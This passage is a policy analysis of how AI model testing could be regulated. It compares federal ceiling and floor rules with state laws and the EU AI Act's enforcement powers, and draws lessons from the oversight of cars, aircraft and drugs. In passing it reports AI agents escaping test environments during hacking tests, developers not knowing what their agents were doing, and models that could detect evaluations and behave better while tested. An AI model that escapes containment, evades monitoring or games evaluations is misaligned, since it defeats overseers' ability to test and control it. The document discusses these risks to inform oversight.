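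Butler would have Congress find the strongest protections in state law and match them. Courts could then resolve any direct conflicts in the ordinary way. If the federal law had New York's deadline, Illinois's audits and California's protection for whistleblowers, few states would have reason to add much, and companies would face nearly uniform rules even though states could still set stricter ones. But the strongest rule of 2027 may be weak by 2029, so Butler's approach needs Congress either to update the law regularly or to set a minimum that states can exceed.

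A floor seems the better choice for now. Nobody yet knows which tests or audits work, and while state laws are so similar, a floor would cost developers little. Congress could add a ceiling later if the state laws diverged. Starting with a ceiling is riskier because its value depends on the agency that implements it. If the Commerce Department were slow to write rules or license verifiers, no state could fill the gap, and companies that benefited from the ceiling would fight any attempt to lift it.

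The state laws will probably have time to show results before Congress passes a comprehensive AI law. At the December panel, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected one within a year.

### The example developer under a ceiling and a floor

Suppose the July version of the FRONTIER Act became law in 2027, with section 9 as a ceiling on state rules, and the example developer planned to launch a model in June 2028. The developer would write its framework to meet the federal rules, pay a licensed verifier and a compliance auditor, and send its incident reports to the Commerce Department. It would no longer owe Illinois an audit or California a summary of its internal risks.

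The company's framework promises a test of the model's safeguards, but the company skips the test and launches on schedule. If prosecutors discover this after 30 days and a court counts each day as a violation, the maximum federal fine is $30 million. A state attorney general who had opted in could also bring the federal case. Without the federal law, the three states together could have fined the company at most $3 million for a first violation, so for this breach the company faces a larger penalty under the federal ceiling than under state law. If the federal law were a floor, the states could add their fines of up to $3 million to the federal one.

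A new state rule would make more difference. Suppose Illinois requires an outside tester to attack a model's safeguards before release. Under the ceiling, the rule is void because it concerns an assessment by an outsider, and the company can launch on day 45. Under a floor, the rule stands. If the tester starts at once and finds a way around the safeguards on day 20, the company has 25 days to repair them. If it needs longer, it must postpone the launch or keep the model out of Illinois, and it could not keep the model out if it planned to publish the weights. If Illinois accepted the federal verifier's tests, the company would not have to pay for the same work twice.

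Illinois could instead require the company to attack the safeguards itself and withhold the model if they fail. The June draft would have voided that rule, but section 9 might not. The company could ask a federal judge to suspend the rule, but it might not get a ruling within 45 days.

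## How the same jobs are divided for AI in Europe and for cars, aircraft and drugs in the United States

The European Union already regulates the testing of AI models, while Congress and the states dispute who may do so in the United States. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, examine general-purpose models, fine their developers and take models off the European market. No American agency has such powers over AI, but federal agencies have long regulated cars, aircraft and drugs, and each divides the five jobs differently.

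| | General-purpose AI in the EU | Cars in the US | Aircraft in the US | Drugs in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the standard | EU law sets broad duties and a code of practice gives the method, but developers set their own risk limits | Federal agency | Federal agency | Federal agency |
| Runs the tests | Developer, with some outside evaluators | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | The company that wants to sell the drug |
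| Checks them | Commission, so far from documents | Agency, on a sample of cars already on sale | Agency and staff inside the manufacturer who act for it | Agency, from the full trial data |
| Decides on release | Developer, unless the Commission intervenes | Manufacturer | Agency | Agency |
| Enforces | Commission, through fines and market restrictions | Agency, through recalls and fines | Agency, through groundings and fines | Agency and the courts |

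### The EU AI Act

The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities could cause large-scale harm. The act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold, though the European Commission is reviewing the figure. Under the main provision, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including by attacking them, then assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

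Article 55 does not specify a test or a passing score. Until European standards bodies publish formal standards, a developer can show that it complies by following a code of practice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method for safety and security. A company that signs the code writes a framework with tiers of risk, the safeguards each tier requires, and its criteria for accepting a risk. It runs light tests throughout development and a full assessment before release, in which it identifies and analyzes the risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

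The company therefore chooses its own passing mark, as it does in California, but the Commission can disagree with that choice. Samwald and colleagues state that following the code is not conclusive evidence of obeying the law, so officials could find that a company had followed its framework but still broken the act because the framework's limits were too loose. An Illinois auditor can't make such a finding. The Commission also sees more than an American state does, because signatories must give it the unredacted framework and, according to the law firm BCLP, a report on each model's risks and safeguards before release.

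Signing is optional. Meta declined in 2025, and a company that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission that it meets Article 55 in some other way.

Article 55 of the act doesn't mention outside experts. The requirement that they test very capable models comes from the code, which makes exceptions when a model is no riskier than one already assessed or when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. A company that hasn't signed the code could argue that its own tests are enough. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, nevertheless told reporters in November that the act obliges developers of these models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese news report.

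#### What the Commission can do

The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Its AI Office does most of the enforcement work. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the office to conduct its own evaluation of a model if the company's answers were not enough to show whether it had complied, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the act's scientific panel. The office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states.

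European officials have far stronger rights of access to AI models than any American testers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets European Commission officials demand a model's weights and source code, and as much access as the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal how they tested the model. When the Commission hires outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI developer in the past 12 months. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would have to explain their agreements with OpenAI, and the Commission may struggle to find experienced testers without such ties.

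The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a model's risk if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the text doesn't make a recall depend on an evaluation. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

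The Commission can act faster in an emergency. Its July regulation lets it keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, without a judge's prior approval, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and, at first sight, a breach of the act. A developer might challenge this power in court, because the Commission based the regulation on articles that authorize it to write procedures, and a temporary ban is arguably more than a procedure.

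#### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29.) Some asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

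On November 6 the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the summer's break-ins. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected anyone in the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

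That is a weak result for a reporting duty. But she added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, and a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, whatever the deadline. The European duty covers more than the American state laws. According to BCLP, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if it injures no one.

The answers arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or possibly January, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Publicly, the Commission has said only that it is assessing the answers.

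Any case would have to settle whether the act covers accidents during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already disputing this in October. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research or development before putting them on the market. OpenAI could argue that this exempts an unreleased model in a hacking test. But Article 55 also requires developers to deal with risks that stem from a model's development, which would mean little if the duty began only at launch. The exemption is harder to claim for a model that was already on sale when it escaped. If the companies win this argument, the Commission will have almost no power over the testing stage, when the summer's incidents happened, despite its strong powers over models on the market.

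The Commission may also lack the capacity to enforce the rules. Its enforcement team started with 38 people, according to McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026). The team can consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who advises on model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). In September the Commission was still building secure environments in which to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarizes, complains that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves and asks the EU to build the means to verify those declarations. So far the Commission has announced no evaluation, restriction or fine.

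American lawmakers could copy the access rules almost word for word, but not the source of the Commission's leverage, which is that most frontier developers are foreign companies that want European customers. A developer unhappy with the EU's rules can release a model elsewhere first, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its Llama models from the EU. An American developer could not give up the American market as easily.

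#### The example developer in Europe

Suppose the example developer has signed the code and wants to launch in Europe on the same day as in the United States. Its training run passed 10^25 operations after a thirtieth of the computing. The developer had to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or sooner if it already knew that the run would pass it. The AI Office would therefore have known about the model long before the 45 days began.

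The company must settle its framework by day 31, two weeks before launch. The code also calls for safeguards that withstand deliberate attacks, so its hacking test alone isn't enough. The company would probably need an outside evaluator too. It sends the AI Office its report by day 45 and can then launch without waiting for an answer.

If the report described a way around the safeguards that the company considered acceptable, the office could disagree, but it would have trouble acting in time. It would first have to consult the board, presumably in writing because the next meeting is expected in early March, and then request access, set a deadline and run its tests. An emergency order would be quicker if the company had skipped the safeguard tests, since that would look like a breach, but it would be harder to justify if the company had run the tests and judged the results too generously.

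The Commission could fine the company up to $80 million, or 3% of its average annual revenue. That is about 11 days of sales, while the maximum fines for a first violation in California, New York and Illinois add up to about ten hours of sales. The Commission could also have the model withdrawn from Europe, but this would work only if customers reached it through the company's own computers.

### Cars: the maker certifies and the agency checks afterwards

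The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the American safety standards for cars, and many of them describe the test precisely. In one, a car carrying dummies hits a rigid barrier at up to 35 miles per hour, and the forces on each dummy's head, chest and legs must stay below fixed limits. The manufacturer decides how to check that a car would pass. It then certifies that the car complies and starts selling it without needing government approval.

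NHTSA later buys some cars from dealers and has laboratories test them. A manufacturer that discovers a safety defect has five working days to tell the agency and must repair the cars free of charge. If it won't, the agency can order a recall and go to court to enforce it.

This works well when a failure is visible and limited, but it can be slow. Honda first recalled cars with defective Takata airbags in 2008. The recalls grew to cover about 67 million airbags in the United States, where exploding inflators killed more than two dozen people. In 2017 Takata pleaded guilty to fraud for giving carmakers false test data. Carmakers had relied partly on what Takata told them when they certified their vehicles, and the public learned of the defect through the deaths it caused.

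AI developers already work much like carmakers, except that no agency has written the standard. Writing one is the hard part. NHTSA could specify the crash test because engineers agree on what a collision does to a body, and some rules still took decades to settle. The agency first proposed requiring airbags or something similar in 1969, but airbags became mandatory in all new cars only with the 1998 model year. An AI standard that took that long could be out of date before it took effect, because a hacking benchmark can become useless in under two years.

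A fixed public test also makes cheating easier. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars carried software that detected an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running. The Environmental Protection Agency, not NHTSA, runs that testing program. An AI model could learn to recognize a test and behave better during it, even if its developers were honest.

Checking after release should be easier for AI than for cars. NHTSA tests only a sample of car models because carmakers sell hundreds of them, while so few companies build frontier AI models that an agency could test every model. A developer can also recall a closed model almost instantly, as Anthropic showed when it switched off Claude Fable 5 for everybody, while car owners have to visit a dealer and many never do.

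But a car crash usually hurts a few people, so an agency can learn from early accidents and prevent later ones. An agency may not have that chance with risks as large as those in the FRONTIER Act's definition, because the first accident may be a catastrophe.

### Aircraft: the agency delegates to the manufacturer's own staff

An airliner can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The FAA writes the standards and the manufacturer does the engineering and testing. Because the agency can't check every calculation itself, it authorizes units inside large manufacturers to make many of the compliance findings on its behalf. These units are staffed by company employees who are supposed to judge the work as the FAA would.

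Boeing's 737 MAX showed how this can fail. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without pilot action and relied on a single sensor at a time. When sensors gave false readings in October 2018 and March 2019, two aircraft crashed and 346 people died.

The House Transportation Committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had made faulty assumptions and withheld information, and that the FAA's oversight had been grossly insufficient. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to react to a false activation of MCAS and called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and its safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The committee also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who acted on the FAA's behalf said they had perceived undue pressure.

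An international panel of aviation regulators found in 2019 that FAA staff did not fully understand MCAS, because Boeing had made it more powerful during development and scattered the information among many documents. The FAA had delegated the review of MCAS without knowing it was dangerous. It also had only a few dozen people overseeing about 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated authority.

Congress tightened the arrangement in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each person who acts for it inside a manufacturer and assign its own advisers to the units where these people work. The act penalizes managers who interfere with unit members and companies that hide safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. Before the FAA delegates any work on the most critical systems, it must check the assumptions about how pilots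 will react. Congress kept delegation because the FAA could not have replaced the manufacturers' engineers. The reforms have helped only partly. In 2024 an expert panel created by the act found that Boeing's new structure still made it possible to retaliate against unit members through their pay.

The most useful lesson for AI is that an agency needs to know which work it can safely delegate. The FAA had decades of experience with aircraft and still delegated the wrong work. The Commerce Department's small testing center would be much less able to decide which parts of a frontier model's safety case it could leave to the developer. The same warning applies to the licensed private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act. They would not be the developer's employees, but that independence would do little good if the developer didn't tell them about its equivalent of the simulator test.

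Like the change to MCAS, a late change to an AI model can invalidate an early assessment. Aviation regulators treat a design as fixed once it is certified and require approval for major changes, but AI developers would find the process far too slow. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX, a revision of an existing aircraft, in January 2012 and received the certificate in March 2017.

An agency could order a closed AI model out of use until its developer fixes it, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA grounded the plane three days after the second crash, after many other countries had already done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months until Boeing had fixed the software.

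### Drugs: the company must prove its case first

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new drug may go on sale, and the company, called the sponsor, has to prove that the drug is safe and effective. The sponsor designs and pays for the trials, which usually take years and grow from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds or thousands of patients. The FDA sets rules for running the trials, often comments on their design beforehand and inspects some of the sites. Its own scientists then analyze the patient data instead of relying on the sponsor's summary.

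The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug in ten months and a priority review in six. It starts counting 60 days after the application arrives, so the company waits about 12 months for a standard review and eight for a priority one. In 2020, however, the FDA authorized Pfizer's Covid vaccine for emergency use three weeks after the company applied. It could do so only because a trial with more than 40,000 volunteers had already produced clear results.

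Companies pay for much of this through fees, which exceed $4 million for a typical new-drug application. They cannot choose their reviewers, and the money goes to the agency as a whole, so a reviewer who decides against a company does not lose a client. Kalkar and colleagues propose a common fund for AI verifiers based on the same principle.

Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. The NSA review in Representative Gottheimer's bill has a similar default. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for the sedative thalidomide. She repeatedly found it incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. If she had accepted the application and then done nothing, the company could have started selling the drug. In 1962 Congress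 required the FDA's explicit approval for every new drug.

The company had meanwhile sent thalidomide to more than a thousand American doctors as an experimental treatment, and the drug harmed some babies in the United States as well. Congress responded by regulating trials too. A sponsor must now submit its plans to the FDA 30 days before it first gives a new drug to people, and the agency can stop the trial. This advance review may be the part of drug law that fits AI best. A similar rule could require developers to file a plan for their riskiest hacking tests, describing how they will isolate the model and who will monitor it, and then wait a short time for objections. That could have led someone to question OpenAI's setup before the Hugging Face break-in.

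The approval stage is harder to copy for AI. Drug trials follow an established method in which researchers give some patients the drug and others a placebo or an existing treatment, then compare the groups on a measure they chose in advance. Researchers can run a similar experiment on whether a model helps novices with biology, but they have no accepted way to estimate how likely a model is to break out of its test environment. A drug also stays the same molecule from the first trial to sale, while a developer may change a model every few weeks.

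The other obstacle is that a ten-month review would take about six times as long as a leading AI model typically keeps its lead, so most of what the reviewers learned would describe an outdated product. The workload would be easier to manage. At the recent pace, developers would release about 24 frontier models a year, while the FDA approves around 50 new drugs a year, though it has thousands of people working on drugs.

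Even a long review can miss a serious risk. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. Some 20 million Americans had taken it by then. Merck could prevent further harm by stopping production, because few people can make a drug at home even if they know the formula. But an AI developer that has published a model's weights can't stop people from copying and running them.
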